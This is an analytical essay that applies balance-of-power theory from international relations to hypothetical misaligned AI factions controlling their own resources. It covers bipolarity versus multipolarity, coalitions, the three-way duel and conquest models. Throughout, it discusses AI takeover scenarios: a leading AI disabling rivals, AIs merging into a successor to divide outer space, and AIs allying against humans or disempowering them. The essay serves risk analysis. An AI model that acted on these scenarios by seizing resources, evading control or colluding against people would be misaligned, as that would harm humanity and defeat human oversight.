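# Bipolar and Multipolar Balances of Power among AI Factions

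## Powers, blocs and AI factions

In a balance of power, strong rivals with no authority above them keep one another from taking control. Diplomatic historians have long used the idea to explain the conduct of European states. Since the 1960s, scholars of international relations have disputed whether peace is more secure with two great powers or with several. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers toward many. Kenneth Waltz argued the same year that a system with two powers is safer.

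The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Suppose several powerful AI systems have conflicting goals and their own resources, and none of them works on humanity's behalf. They might hold each other in check for a while. Would two systems do so for longer than five? How much damage would follow when the balance broke down, and what could people do before then? The literature on states can help a good deal with these questions if its terms also apply to AI systems, but some of those terms have caused problems even when applied to states.

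### Counting powers and counting blocs

A pole is an actor strong enough that no other can safely ignore it. A bipolar system has two poles, a tripolar system three, and a multipolar system three or more. A bloc is a group of allied powers.

Europe in the summer of 1914 had at least five great powers but only two blocs, with Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and France, Russia and Britain on the other. The system was multipolar if one counts powers but bipolar if one counts blocs. Scholars can therefore cite 1914 as evidence for a theory that blames war on either condition.

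In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), the political scientist Frank Wayman proposed measuring polarity in two separate ways, by how power is distributed and by how the members of a system group into camps. A system is "power bipolar" when two hostile powers are so much stronger than the rest that each can defend itself without help, and "power multipolar" when strength is more evenly spread but hostility is still high. It is "cluster bipolar" when nearly all its members belong to one of two hostile camps and hardly any stand between them, and "cluster multipolar" when members are scattered, with many go-betweens and loyalties that cut across the lines of conflict. Wayman found a period of European history that fit each of the four combinations.

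| | Two hostile camps | Scattered alignments |
|---|---|---|
| Several powers | Second World War | Between the First World War and Hitler's rise |
| Two powers | Early 1950s | Early 1970s |

The early 1970s belong in the last box more because trade and other economic ties had begun to form across the Cold War alliances than because those alliances had dissolved.

Self-sufficiency matters more in these definitions than size. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, with or without allies. Germany in 1914 had only one ally in Europe and depended on it. The distinction mattered to Wayman because he thought that having two powers limits the size of wars, while having two blocs makes war more likely. Five AI factions in two alliances would therefore resemble the Europe of 1914 rather than the Cold War.

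### How rivals answer each other's strength

A power that faces a stronger rival can build up its own strength, which scholars call internal balancing, or look for allies, which they call external balancing. A state balances internally by adding divisions or missiles, while an AI system would presumably add computing power, factories or better versions of itself. When there are only two powers, external balancing helps little, because no smaller ally can change the result much. With three or more, it may decide the outcome, but it can also fail in opposite ways.

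Buck-passing means leaving others to stop a dangerous power. In the 1930s some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and Russia would check or exhaust each other while their own countries stood aside. Chain-ganging is the opposite error, in which a power follows an ally into war because its own security depends on that ally's survival. The main example in Christensen and Snyder's *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) is the outbreak of war in 1914, with Germany bound to Austria-Hungary and Russia to France. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) rejects both the example and the logic behind it.

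Much depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy attack is compared with defence. This balance can shift with the scale of effort as well as with the weapon. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives an example from computer security. If an attacker and a defender can each find only one flaw in a system, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. If both can search far more thoroughly, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws and gain the advantage. Rivals' beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Christensen and Snyder argue that European governments misjudged it before both world wars, expecting attack to have the advantage in 1914 and defence to have it in 1939.

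A standoff is a period in which rivals could fight but do not, because each expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. Even a power that would prefer peace may end a standoff with a preventive attack, which is an attack made now because the power expects to be relatively weaker later.

### AI factions and the premise

An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act on shared goals and control their own computing power and other resources. This definition follows the usual treatment of states, where a large and varied population counts as a single actor if it behaves like one. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019), for example, uses "agent" for both an individual and a collection of individuals acting in concert. A hundred thousand copies of one model with a common goal would therefore be one faction, while two copies that had developed incompatible goals would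 be two, though it could be hard to tell these cases apart from outside.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists three properties that such systems would need. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world; and that model represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining or losing power. They would also need to control resources. A very capable system on a company's servers is not a faction as long as the company can take the servers away. Readers of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario written with the forecasting group AI Futures Project at the start of 2026, asked when AIs would stop depending on companies for their hardware. One answer in the comments was that this happens once the AI has enough military power on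 its side to stop anyone from taking its resources. That threshold seems about right.

The premise is that several factions of this kind exist, they are similar in strength, none serves humanity, and none can eliminate the others without heavy losses. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), describes almost the same situation, in which AIs with different goals each have partial power and, for a significant but limited time, none can destroy or control the rest. The premise here is a little weaker than Wu's because a faction may be able to eliminate the others if it accepts heavy losses. War remains possible, but the losses they expect deter the factions from starting one.

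The premise that no AI faction serves humanity rests on the argument that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. A system whose goals came out wrong in training could seek all three in pursuit of something no human wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats this argument, but also quotes a 2023 review of the evidence which concluded that nobody can be very confident either that the risk is large or that it is absent. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The premise is therefore an assumption, and it removes the most hopeful part of some earlier arguments, the possibility that some AIs would side with humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many superintelligences to one partly because, if a tenth of all such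 systems turned out well, a large population would include some that took humanity's side.

Similar strength is a demanding assumption too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out when a leading AI could simply disable its nearest follower. Let L be the time by which the follower lags behind, A the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, and D the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. The leader can strike at time A and the follower is safe from time L + D, so the leader wins outright if

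A < L + D.

A standoff requires attacks to be slow relative to both the lag and the defence. In the model, a single winner is almost certain when the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. The probability drops to about 0.3 per cent when the lag is 15 and an attack takes 30, with the same defence time. The modellers provisionally think attacks will probably be quick relative to both the lag and the defence, which points toward a single winner.

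The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) leans weakly the other way. A self-improving AI's lead becomes decisive only if the AI can double its capability in much less time than its closest competitor needs to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, the leader in a close race completes few such cycles before its competitors catch up. The essay uses the term "AI-oligopoly" for a world with a small number of competing AIs, which is the situation the premise describes. In a world with a vast population of AIs, the tools of economics and evolutionary theory would fit better than those of game theory.

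### Three ways out of a standoff

War is the most familiar way for a balance of power to end, and it starts when at least one faction decides that attacking is better than waiting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that a single faction with no net reason to refrain from seizing power is enough to make some conflict unavoidable. A war may leave one victor, leave fewer factions, or settle nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about the last case, a long and fruitless war with humanity as its "civilian casualty".

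In a merger, which is rare among states, rivals end their standoff by agreeing to act as one. This goes further than an alliance, because allies remain separate powers and can desert each other. The AI Futures Project scenario contains two versions. In the first, a Chinese system and a stolen American one form something like a merged company, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both so entangled that neither system can easily defect. Later, three AIs that could do each other great harm design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a division of outer space that gives 50 per cent to one, 25 per cent to another, and 25 per cent to a third that holds its share for the United States and its allies. The three AIs are not quite sure that they have built this bargain into their successor's goals.

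The scenario departs from the premise in an important way because the third AI is loyal to people, and humanity gets its quarter through that AI. Without it, no party to the bargain would have a reason to reserve a share for humans. Unequal AIs also might not strike such bargains easily. *AI 2027 Response*, a criticism of the group's earlier scenario AI 2027, argues that the cooperation in that story is implausible given the imbalance of power between the parties and the difficulty of negotiating.

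Or one faction may outgrow the rest without attacking anyone. The research organisation Forethought has studied this route for countries. Ordinary exponential growth preserves relative size: if two economies both double every 30 years, the larger stays ahead by the same ratio. But if AI makes output itself produce more labour, growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) output follows the curve

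Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k a constant. The curve shoots upward as t approaches 1/(kY₀), so an economy that starts twice as large gets there in half the time (real economies would run into physical limits first). Trade complicates this. A country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the others if they trade among themselves, because together they form an economy three times its size. The leader needs more than half.

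Whether an AI faction meets that condition depends partly on how many factions there are. With two, any lead puts the larger above one half. With three, at 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the smaller two have 60 per cent between them and can keep up if they trust each other enough to pool their efforts. Forethought regards copying as the more serious obstacle for the leader, since those who lag can adopt what the leader had to discover, and a country that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. An AI faction that acted on shared goals might have no such companies to restrain, so copying could well be a smaller obstacle for it than for the countries Forethought had in mind, although spying and theft would remain.

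### Stability and three yardsticks

Authors who disagree about whether two powers or several are more stable do not always mean the same thing by "stable". Deutsch and Singer defined stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, no nation comes to dominate, most members survive and no large-scale war breaks out. Waltz, in his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), counted a system as stable, whether or not it was at peace, if it remained without a ruler and the number of its great powers did not change significantly.

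The two meanings do not always apply together. The First World War killed millions, but Europe still had several great powers afterwards. The Cold War ended without a battle between the two superpowers, yet only one of them remained. An AI merger would be the extreme case, since it might involve no violence at all and would leave no rivals.

It is clearer to ask separately how long the standoff lasts and how destructive its end is. The standoff ends when the factions go to war or merge, or when one has outgrown the rest. Its destructiveness includes harm to bystanders as well as to the factions, since a war that leaves the factions largely intact might still ruin the places where people live.

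The remaining question is how far humans keep their lives, resources and freedom of action while the standoff lasts. The worst outcome is what Carlsmith calls the permanent disempowerment of practically all of humanity. Rivalry might prevent this. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a series of worlds in which humanity's position gets steadily weaker. In this series, humans are in a stronger position when a superintelligence must compete with rivals for what they produce than when it has no rivals. Wu adds that a faction might block another's attempt to exterminate people if it thought the other would gain more than it would from their disappearance.

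Rivalry could also lead AIs to attack people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* points out that one of two hostile AIs might move against humans first to gain an advantage over the other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* raises the possibility that the factions would unite against people before turning to their own quarrels. The resulting standoff might last a very long time, with everything humans used to own divided peacefully between the factions.

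## The theoretical dispute over two powers and several

Before the 1960s, most writers on the balance of power thought that several great powers were safer than two. When there are several, a power that grows threatening can expect the others to combine against it, and a power that loses one partner can look for another. *International Subsystems* (1970) credits the political scientist Morton Kaplan with codifying this classical view and contrasts it with the view of Waltz, who pointed to the relatively peaceful years since 1945.

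### Waltz's case for two powers

Waltz first made his case in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), built it into a general theory in 1979, and restated it most compactly in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). He starts from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the powers. Each must look after its own safety, and what makes one safer tends to make its rivals less safe. War can therefore break out even if every power wants only to survive. Waltz asks how the number of great powers changes the expected frequency of war, not why particular wars began.

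In his view, peace under anarchy depends on whether the main powers notice dangerous developments and respond to them in a measured way. Two powers notice them easily, because each knows that the other is its main enemy. Anything that affected the fortunes of one superpower concerned the other, so when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not dismiss the Koreans as a distant people of whom Americans knew nothing, as Neville Chamberlain had dismissed the Czechs in 1938.

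When there are only two powers, neither can easily avoid responding to a threat. A power in a group of five can hope that someone else will deal with it, and an aggressor can hope that its opponents will all think this way and fail to unite. Waltz believes that two German chancellors, Bethmann Hollweg in 1914 and later Hitler, gambled on a divided opposition. During the Cold War, however, no ally could have taken the place of the United States in resisting the Soviet Union.

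Alliances of near equals also cause trouble because they cannot do without any member, so in a crisis the weakest or most reckless ally may set the policy of all. Waltz argues that powers free to change partners have less freedom of strategy, because each has to satisfy its present allies while staying attractive to possible new ones. A dominant leader of a fixed alliance can do more or less as it likes. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States dissociated itself from them and put Britain under heavy financial pressure without endangering its own security. In 1914, Germany depended too heavily on Austria-Hungary to treat it that way.

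This argument assumes a wide gap between the top two powers and everyone else. If a third party could tip the balance by changing sides, both leaders would have to compete for its support, and the difficulties of alliance among equals would return. The argument also assumes that the relative strength of the two stays fairly steady. Dale Copeland later objected that a declining power has more reason to strike first when it has only one rival to defeat.

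### Overreaction and miscalculation

Waltz accepts that two powers that watch everything will sometimes respond to things they could have ignored. He regards overreaction as the typical danger with two powers and miscalculation as the typical danger with several. He thinks miscalculation is worse because it may let a threat grow until only a major war can stop it, while overreaction wastes money on unneeded arms and perhaps leads to some limited wars.

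For the same reason, Waltz worries more when there are no crises than when there are. A crisis occurs when one state tries to change something and another resists, so a series of crises is at least a sign that some state is resisting. The early Cold War had many such crises. When communist guerrillas fought in Greece, the United States answered with the Truman Doctrine, a promise to support governments under such pressure. When the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, the West responded with the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance, and the Soviet side replied with the Cominform and the Warsaw Pact. Yet the two superpowers, both inexperienced in world politics and known for impulsive behaviour, became cautious whenever it mattered. Waltz attributes much of that caution to their situation. A government with only one serious opponent sees the benefit of a measured response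 more clearly and suffers more for a rash one.

His ranking of the two errors holds only if the damage from overreaction is limited. The Cold War conflicts in Korea and Vietnam were limited wars for the superpowers, but they killed millions of people. The superpowers' own safety also depended on no crisis escalating out of control. If a false alarm could set off an all-out attack, overreaction would be at least as dangerous as miscalculation.

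Nuclear weapons helped keep Cold War crises from becoming wars. Waltz finds it difficult to believe that having two powers explains the long peace by itself, since some of the crises after 1945 would probably have led to war in earlier times. A state that risks losing several cities to nuclear weapons stops asking whether it would win. But these weapons should restrain five powers as well as two, provided that each could still retaliate after being hit. The Cold War therefore cannot show how much of the peace was due to the number of powers. Waltz puts the probability of major war among nuclear states at close to zero, and if he is right, the number of powers matters much less today than it did in 1914.

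Christensen and Snyder noticed a tension in Waltz's argument. He holds that a superpower can lose small allies without endangering itself, because its security rests on its own strength, but also that it will react to every threat against them, because nobody else can. Christensen and Snyder give the first claim priority. They argue that a superpower should commit to a small ally only what that ally is worth, which is never much, and that when the real superpowers committed more, domestic politics or mistaken ideas were to blame.

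This makes the theory more consistent but weakens part of Waltz's argument. If distant events hardly affect a superpower's security, it has less reason to watch them all closely, and Waltz considered that vigilance one of the main benefits of having two powers. His argument requires the stakes in each dispute to be high enough to hold both sides' attention but low enough that neither would fight a major war over them. The Cold War may have met both conditions, but having two powers does not guarantee either.

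### Fewer pairs, smaller imbalances, simpler calculation

In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) reached the same conclusion as Waltz by a partly different route. Writing as the Cold War ended, he predicted that Europe would become more violent if both superpowers withdrew from it. He defined stability as the absence of wars and major crises, so he would count the crises that reassured Waltz as instability.

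Mearsheimer argues partly from the number of pairs of states that could fight each other. Other things being equal, he says, more pairs mean more wars. Two great powers form one pair, while five form ten. Small states add more pairs in a multipolar system because they can choose their partners or stay unattached, whereas two superpowers usually demand their loyalty and leave them little opportunity to fight each other. Mearsheimer grants that a war involving at most one great power is likely to be less devastating than a war between two, but he adds that local wars tend to spread.

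Imbalances are also more common among several powers than between two. Two powers can combine against a third, or a strong power can bully a weaker one. The rest could prevent this by joining forces in time, but some may leave the task to others, and others may not believe they are in danger until the aggressor wins its first victories. Even willing partners may be separated from the aggressor by a buffer state, and they need time to negotiate, which gives the aggressor a reason to strike before they finish. If powers lose faith that a coalition will form, they may join the aggressor instead, which makes a coalition even less likely.

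The weaker of two superpowers avoids these problems because it has no possible partners. It has to rely on internal balancing, which it controls more fully than it could control an ally. Mearsheimer infers that two-power systems tend toward equality, which he treats as a separate cause of peace. He gives the most weight to the ratio of power between the leader and its nearest competitor, because Europe's largest wars, from the time of Charles V to that of Hitler, mostly grew out of one leading state's attempt to dominate the others.

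It is doubtful, however, that two powers will tend toward equality. The weaker power must rely on itself, so it has a strong motive to catch up, but it may lack the means. If its economy is too small or the leader grows faster, it will fall further behind, and no other great power can make up the difference. Mearsheimer says that bullying and ganging up are both unknown in a two-power system. Ganging up is impossible because it takes three powers, but bullying is absent only if the two are already roughly equal, which is what he needs to show.

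Mearsheimer is more convincing when he argues that calculation is simpler with one opponent. Two rivals learn over time what each will tolerate, and come to follow what he calls the rules of the road. When alliances shift, the powers must work out these rules again with each new adversary, and one may unintentionally push another too far. They can also misjudge who will fight on which side. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), likewise holds that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies with the number of powers, and that the strength and unity of coalitions are hard to estimate.

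The number of possible coalitions grows very quickly. If n powers all join one of two opposing sides, they can divide in

2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

ways. That is one way for two powers, 3 for three, 15 for five and 127 for eight. If some of them may stay neutral, five powers can line up in 90 ways and eight in 3,025. Geography and old quarrels rule out most of these in practice, but a government planning for war still has many more cases to consider than if it had only one possible enemy.

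Does uncertainty of this kind make war more likely? It depends on what defeat would cost. Suppose that an attack brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails, and that p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of success. The attack is worth making only if

p > L / (G + L).

If a power would gain as much from winning as it would lose from defeat, it should attack whenever it thinks success more likely than failure, and doubts about whether its opponents will unite may be enough to tempt it. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it has to be more than 99 per cent sure of success, and even a small chance that a third power will intervene should hold it back. Waltz reasons in much this way about nuclear weapons when he writes that deterrence requires "uncertainty of response, not certainty". Mearsheimer's view that certainty strengthens peace therefore applies better to wars that the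 loser can survive.

Mearsheimer acknowledges that his case rests chiefly on deduction. Europe had several great powers from the beginning of its state system until 1945, so its earlier history offers no two-power period for comparison. Among the ancient examples, Athens fought Sparta and Rome fought Carthage. These wars do not support his case, though he considers the records too sketchy to decide the matter.

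### More ties and less attention

Deutsch and Singer begin with the same pairs and see opportunities in them, since any two independent powers can trade and bargain as well as fight. As the number of pairs grows, a power's opponent on one question is more likely to be its partner on another, and a quarrel with one country is more likely to damage its relations with a third. These cross-cutting ties prevent a single quarrel from dividing the whole system. Two powers have only one relationship between them, so each new dispute adds to the same hostility.

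Waltz takes nearly the opposite view of economic ties. He thinks the Cold War had an advantage in that the United States and the Soviet Union did so little business with each other. They had fewer reasons to quarrel than Britain, France and Germany once had, and they could leave each other alone if they wished. Counting ties will not settle this disagreement, because a power that would lose heavily by breaking a tie has a reason to keep the peace, but a power that fears its dependence on a rival may want to end that dependence by force.

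Alliances can also cancel the benefit of having more powers. Five powers form ten pairs, but if they split into blocs of three and two, six of those pairs are between members of different blocs. If the blocs stop dealing with each other, the only remaining ties are between allies, where they do least to prevent war. The argument therefore depends on the powers' independence as well as their number.

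Deutsch and Singer consider the most dangerous system to be "tight bipolarity", in which two leading powers each head a disciplined bloc. When they compare it with a world of several independent powers, they change both the number of powers and the number of blocs. Waltz has in mind what Wayman later called a power-bipolar system. If Wayman was right to separate the effects of powers from those of blocs, both sides of the dispute could be partly right.

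The other half of their case concerns attention. Governments can deal with only so much at once. If a power divides its attention evenly among n − 1 others, each of them gets a share of

1 / (n − 1).

Deutsch and Singer suppose that a nation must give another some minimum share of its attention before it will behave in ways that lead toward war. If enough powers compete for its attention, no quarrel receives that minimum. If the minimum were 20 per cent, for example, the average share would be above it with two, three or five powers and would fall below it only once there were seven.

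An average is a poor guide here, because a power can concentrate on one rival. In a system of eight, a government might give 70 per cent of its attention to a hated neighbour and 5 per cent to each of the other six. The rival that gets the most attention must get at least the average share, so the formula sets a lower limit on the attention a power gives its chief rival, while Deutsch and Singer need an upper limit. To get one, they would have to show that attention spreads out as the number of powers grows. They also have to assume that a power's total attention is more or less fixed, which may be less true of AI systems than of governments.

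Waltz accepts that several rivals divide a power's attention, but he expects this to make the power less calm. In his view, an inattentive power overlooks dangers and misjudges other powers' intentions.

Deutsch and Singer conclude that even a multipolar system run on balance-of-power principles destroys itself over a long enough period. If powers sometimes eliminate one another and new ones seldom appear, their number must fall. They cite the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They still judge tight bipolarity to be substantially less stable in both the short and the long run. They hoped that a move toward more powers in the 1960s would allow time to find a better basis for world order, provided that the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed or controlled. They do not consider the effects of any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness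 of weapons.

### One pair count and two conclusions

Mearsheimer and Deutsch and Singer both rely on the number of pairs among n powers, which is

n(n − 1) / 2.

They draw opposite conclusions from it because they make different assumptions about how the risk within each pair changes as the number grows. Mearsheimer, with his "other things being equal", holds that risk constant. Deutsch and Singer expect it to fall, and their conclusion depends on it falling fast enough to make up for the additional pairs.

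A rough calculation can show how fast the risk of war per pair would have to fall as the number of powers grows. The expected number of wars between two powers is set at 1. If the risk per pair never changes, the expected number for n powers equals the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. If the risk is proportional to the attention that one side gives the other, the number of pairs is multiplied by 1/(n − 1), which gives n/2. If the risk is proportional to the product of both sides' attention, the result is n/(2(n − 1)).

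| Powers | Pairs | Average attention share | Expected wars, constant risk per pair | Expected wars, risk depends on one side's attention | Expected wars, risk depends on both sides' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 28 | 4 | 0.57 |

Divided attention makes war less frequent only in the last column, which would fairly describe wars that grow out of mutual provocation. In these wars, each side watches the other, answers its moves and raises the stakes, so the quarrel dies down if either side is too busy to respond. Deutsch and Singer seem to have had this sort of war in mind.

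In a planned attack, the attacker alone decides, so the column for one side's attention fits better. In that column, eight powers fight four times as many wars as two. Even this may understate the danger of having many powers, because a victim whose attention is elsewhere is easier to surprise and distracted bystanders are slower to help. Divided attention could therefore raise the risk within each pair, which is the danger Waltz describes. Much of the dispute thus depends on whether powers usually slide into war together or one of them chooses it.

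The danger also depends on whether it is measured for a single power or for the whole system. When risk depends on one side's attention, each power can expect the same number of wars however many powers there are, because the additional wars are spread over additional participants. A historian counting wars and a government worried about its own safety could therefore disagree about whether eight powers are more dangerous than two. People living among the powers would be closer to the historian's view, since any of those wars might reach them.

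### Rosecrance's compromise

The severity of wars matters as well as their frequency, because a few large wars can do more harm than many small ones. In *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, Rosecrance (1966) partly agreed with both sides. He expected more conflicts among several powers, because they have more interests that can clash, but he thought these conflicts would be less important. He expected two powers to have fewer but more serious conflicts, because each would treat any gain by the other as its own loss.

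He preferred a mixture that he called bi-multipolarity. Two leading powers would keep conflicts in the rest of the world under control, while several lesser but still substantial powers would mediate between the two and act as buffers.

The lesser powers would need just the right strength. If they are too weak, the superpowers can ignore their mediation, and the system is bipolar in Waltz's sense. If they are strong enough to tip the balance, both superpowers will try to recruit them as allies, and they may not stay neutral for long. On Waltz's principles, the mixture would therefore tend to become either bipolar or multipolar. Rosecrance could reply that influence comes in degrees, and that the superpowers may have reason to listen to a middle power even if it could not decide a war.

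Rosecrance's trade-off depends on wars among several powers staying small. In one column of the table, eight powers fight four times as many wars as two, so they do less harm overall only if their average war is less than a quarter as destructive. That is plausible if two of the eight fight and the other six stay out. But if allies join in, a single quarrel can involve the whole system, and wars among several powers would then be both frequent and large.

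### Two opposite errors among several powers

Waltz blames both world wars on the presence of several powers, but for opposite reasons: chain-ganging in 1914 and buck-passing in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder object that a theory that accounts for both a policy and its opposite explains neither. A government also can't use the theory to choose a policy, because the theory implies only that it should avoid doing too much or too little.

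They consider this a small problem for Waltz, who mainly wanted to show that a system of several powers is more prone to failure than a system of two. It still troubles them a little, because Waltz also holds that states learn how to behave from the rewards and punishments of the system they live in, and it is hard to see what states could learn from a system that encourages two opposite mistakes.

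Christensen and Snyder propose that governments make one error or the other depending on whether they believe attack or defence has the advantage. If attack seems easy, an ally might collapse within weeks of being invaded. Its partners need it to maintain the balance, so they cannot risk waiting. They promise support in advance, whatever the quarrel is about, and commit their full strength at the start. If defence seems easy, the victim will probably hold out alone for a long time, and even a victorious aggressor will finish the war exhausted. A power that stays out keeps its forces intact and loses little by waiting. The other powers reason the same way, so none of them acts.

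| | Defence seems easier | Attack seems easier |
|---|---|---|
| Several powers | Buck-passing | Chain-ganging |
| Two powers | Neither | Neither |

Two powers avoid both errors for the reasons Waltz gave. Neither needs its small allies enough to follow them into a war, and neither can expect a small ally to hold off the other superpower alone.

Christensen and Snyder include beliefs in their theory because they think governments misjudged the balance between offence and defence before both wars. They suggest that governments may generalise from the last major war, as those of the 1930s did from the trench warfare of the First World War. Beliefs may also depend on who controls strategy, since armed forces left to themselves tend to favour the offensive, while civilians who want to stay out of a war may look for strategic reasons to believe in defence. Nobody can easily choose the number of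 great powers, but governments have at least some influence over weapons and over what their own soldiers and officials believe about them.

The explanation seems simple partly because it holds some conditions constant. Christensen and Snyder assume an aggressive power at the centre of a continent, with potential allies on either side. Under other conditions, a belief that attack is easy could have different effects. They note that it may lead weak powers to try a surprise attack and declining powers to try a preventive one. Alliances may also be tight for reasons other than fear of an ally's collapse, or loose for reasons other than confidence in defence. For example, the losses of 1914–18 might simply have made governments unwilling to fight. Christensen and Snyder reply that Stalin also passed the buck, though bloodshed did not trouble him.

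Testing the theory requires evidence of what governments believed about attack and defence before they chose their alliances, because a scholar who infers those beliefs from the alliances will always find that the two agree.

The table also groups all systems of more than two powers in one row, though the number of powers probably affects which error is more likely. Chain-ganging requires an ally too important to lose. Losing an ally halves a bloc's strength when four equal powers form two blocs of two, but reduces it by only a quarter when eight form two blocs of four. Buck-passing should become more common as the number of powers rises, and Mearsheimer observes that it is most common when many states must combine to stop an aggressor. Given the same beliefs about attack and defence, four powers would therefore be more inclined to follow their allies into war, and eight to leave the fighting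 to others. Three powers are a special case, because if two combine, the third has no great power left to ally with.

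## Models of coalitions among three or more rivals

Game theorists have found several reasons why, in a system of only three powers, one may survive even when the other two combine against it. Most of these reasons concern what the two attackers would do to each other afterwards.

### The three-way duel

In a puzzle that goes back to at least 1946, three people with pistols take turns firing until only one is left. The weakest shooter hits with probability 1/3, the middle one with probability 2/3, and the best never misses. They fire in that order. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* sets out the usual rules, with balloons as targets instead of people. All three know one another's accuracy, each may aim at either opponent or waste the shot by firing at the ground, and each wants to be the last one standing.

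The weakest shooter does better to fire at the ground than at either rival. Killing the middle shooter would be fatal, because the best shooter fires next. Killing the best shooter is less bad, but it gives the middle shooter the first turn in the duel that follows.

The proof starts from an ordinary duel. Let x be the accuracy of the person who fires first and y the accuracy of the other. The first wins immediately with probability x, and if both miss, they are back where they began. The first person's chance of winning, f, therefore satisfies f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f, which gives

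f = x / (x + y − xy).

If the weakest fires first against the middle shot, this comes to 3/7.

Now suppose that all three are alive and the weakest wastes the opening shot. The middle shot has to fire at the best, who would otherwise kill the middle shot on the next turn in order to be left with the easier opponent. With probability 2/3 the best shot dies, and the weakest gets the first turn against the middle shot. With probability 1/3 the middle shot misses and then dies, and the weakest has a single chance to hit the best. The probabilities of winning are

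weakest: (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63

middle: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63

best: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63.

The weakest shooter wins about 40 per cent of the time and the best only 22 per cent. The weakest's chance would have been 31 per cent if it had aimed its opening shot at the best shooter, and 26 per cent if it had aimed at the middle one. Buck-passing helps the weakest because the other two have to fight each other and it gets the first turn against the survivor.

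The result depends on the rules. Ferguson writes that the least accurate player always fires at the ground in this version, but Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, found that for some accuracies it is better to fire at the most accurate player. With accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, for example, the weakest player wins 27.6 per cent of the time by firing the first shot at the ground and 28.5 per cent by firing it at the most accurate player, because the middle player is too inaccurate to be relied on to eliminate that rival.

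The order of firing matters even more. If chance decides who fires next, missing on purpose no longer secures a better turn later, so everyone fires at the strongest remaining opponent. With the original accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the players' chances of winning become 29, 33 and 37.5 per cent respectively, and the most accurate player is again the most likely to win. With accuracies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the chances are 37, 33 and 30 per cent, and the least accurate player is the most likely to win. Amengual and Toral show that the most accurate player has the best chance for most combinations of accuracy under this rule. That player's chances fall as more players join, because all the others aim at it.

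Ferguson also let the players choose their accuracies, one after another, before a duel with random turns. The first player does best to choose 1/2, the second 1, and the third a little less than 1/2. Their chances of winning are then about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. Choosing to be almost perfect would reduce the third player's chance to 2/5. In a contest like this, a rival may prefer to stay weak, which is the opposite of what one would expect from internal balancing.

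The players in a three-way duel have a reason to shoot each other only because just one can win. If they cared only about surviving, all three could fire at the ground forever, and none could do better by aiming at another player. The duel is therefore more useful for predicting how a fight will go after a standoff fails than for predicting whether the standoff will fail. It also leaves out the strength gained by conquest, because killing an opponent doesn't make a player more accurate.

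### When attackers keep what they seize

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) models conquest among powers that hold a fixed total of resources, R, and can seize them from one another. A power with more than R/2 can defeat all the others together, so every power tries to stop any rival from exceeding R/2. Wagner calls a system stable if its members survive, even if they fight. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) used the same definition to test predictions of this kind in a seven-player simulation run over the internet.

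Suppose three powers hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of all resources, and the larger two attack the smallest. If the victim concentrates its forces on one attacker, the other advances unopposed and gains faster. If the unopposed attacker passes 50 per cent, its partner will fall next, so the partner has to change sides before then, and the victim accepts its help. The victim survives but loses territory. How much it keeps depends on how quickly an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the other two need to redirect their forces.

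The victim is safe because its attackers cannot stop each other from taking too much. Wagner suggests that the American and Soviet quarrel over how to divide Germany after 1945 may be an example.

Two other theorists, Robert Powell and Emerson Niou, pointed out to Wagner that the victim might do better by giving up some of its share. In the example, it could give 10 points to the largest power, which would then hold half, leaving shares of 50, 35 and 15. The largest power could not defeat the other two together, and they could not defeat it. The smaller two could not safely fight each other either, because the largest would take advantage. The victim would lose less this way than it would in the war. It would also give up the least by choosing the largest power, which needs the fewest points to reach half.

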